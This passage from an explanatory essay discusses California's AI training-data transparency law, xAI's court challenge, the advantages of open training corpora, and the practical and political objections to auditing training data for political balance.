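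Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026) explains that California's law also applies to firms that fine-tune or substantially modify a model, so an integrator with a public chatbot may have to describe its own training examples. The law exempts national security, military and defense systems available only to a federal entity. A dedicated military model might therefore have less public documentation than the commercial version.

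xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law. One of its arguments was that California was trying to influence the views its models express by targeting the data that goes into them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the March decision in which Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. Bernal found nothing in the statute to support that argument. He accepted that some people would choose or avoid models because of "perceived political biases in training datasets", and thought consumers were entitled to do so.

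His reasoning would only partly help a federal agency. He stressed that nothing in the statute indicated a plan to regulate or censor models based on their datasets. But an agency that asked for political statistics to enforce ideological neutrality would be using the answers to decide which models qualify. It would have to rely on a buyer's freedom to ask about a product, which California couldn't do because it was regulating products sold to everybody.

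The law remains in force, but xAI has appealed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on November 18, 2026 and had not published a decision by November 28. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, Popular AI reports. Bernal himself saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its First Amendment claim. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear an appeals ruling could undermine other disclosure laws across the country.

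Hickok's organization, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, joined prominent AI researchers in a brief supporting California. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), they argued that undisclosed data can conceal several problems, including benchmark contamination, where a model has trained on the questions used to test it. Records of the data could rule out such contamination for a vendor's even-handedness score.

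### What an open corpus adds

Open developers were quicker to publish good summaries. Blankvoort and colleagues searched in January 2026 and found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They graded the five documents they found against 242 criteria. Apertus, a family of open models from a Swiss public initiative, scored highest for transparency at 93%. SmolLM3, from Hugging Face, got 82.5%. A data summary Microsoft posted with Phi-4, whose weights are public, got 33%, though Microsoft hadn't labeled it as the official EU document. A high grade means that a developer filled in the form well, not that the corpus is balanced.

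The main advantage of a fully open model is that nobody has to rely on the form. Ceron and colleagues could measure the political lean of several corpora only because the developers had released them. If the developer also publishes its filtering code and names the version of Common Crawl it used, an outsider can rerun the filter on the original pages and reconstruct the log of what it removed. A laboratory with enough money can then train comparison models. With a closed model, every step of this work requires the developer's permission.

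An open corpus still can't reveal its developer's motives. The developer might have chosen a scorer for its political slant and described it as a quality filter. But outsiders could at least show that the scorer favored one side and ask the developer to explain why.

Open corpora also provide some indirect evidence about closed ones. Many closed developers start from Common Crawl too, so their raw material probably leans in a similar direction. But they then add licensed archives, apply their own filters and write their own post-training examples, so the final training data may be very different. A study of an open corpus can therefore suggest questions for a closed developer, but it can establish almost nothing about what that developer did. An agency could instead buy a model whose corpus is open, though few will choose SmolLM3, which has only 3 billion parameters, over a leading commercial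 chatbot just because they can read its corpus.

### Objections to opening the records

Developers object first that their data is a trade secret. xAI's complaint called training datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI later argued that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. That fear is reasonable for a full list of sources and weights. California replied that xAI hadn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish, and Bernal criticized the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

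A political audit can avoid most of the problem, because the auditor could report removal rates by political leaning, and whether the stated reasons were valid, without naming any source. Confidential inspection of a corpus is also feasible. In a copyright suit by Sarah Silverman and other authors, OpenAI agreed in 2024 to let the authors' side examine training data in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection.

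Developers are also reluctant to share records of their sources because the records can become evidence in a copyright lawsuit. The AI Accountability Lab noticed that the EU summaries listed none of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training. A confidentiality agreement wouldn't necessarily stop a court from ordering an auditor to hand over notes, but the auditor can reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises and taking away only totals. Beyond that, the objection deserves limited sympathy, because an agency has no duty to help a vendor hide infringement.

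Scale is a more practical difficulty. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects that a different California bill would make developers identify the copyrighted works they trained on when that information often doesn't exist. An auditor can estimate political balance from a random sample, without such an inventory. If 6% of documents are political, as in one of the open corpora, a sample of 160,000 would contain about 9,600 political ones, enough to estimate the left-leaning share within one percentage point, apart from labeling errors. Having a model label the whole sample would cost $160, assuming 1,000 tokens per document and $1 per million tokens.

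An auditor can use a random sample to check the broad balance of the data, but not to find a targeted deletion. If the 4,000 economics papers came from a raw collection of 10 billion documents, a random sample of 160,000 would almost certainly contain none of them. The auditor would have to search the logs for work on wages, and would need some reason to suspect that such work had been removed.

The hardest objection to answer is that officials could use audits to press for their own slant. An official who learns which outlets a developer dropped could demand that it restore the ones the official favors. Confidentiality protects the developer's secrets, but it also hides such demands from the public. An agency could limit the danger by having an independent auditor, acceptable to both the agency and the developer, answer a fixed list of questions and show officials only the answers. The agency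 could also publish the questions, the method and the totals.

Someone would still have to decide which totals matter. In the filter example, an official who wanted more right-leaning text could cite the removal rates, and one who wanted to leave the filter alone could cite the remaining mix. Writing the measure and the acceptable gap into the contract before anyone opens the logs would at least stop officials from picking the figure that supports the result they want.
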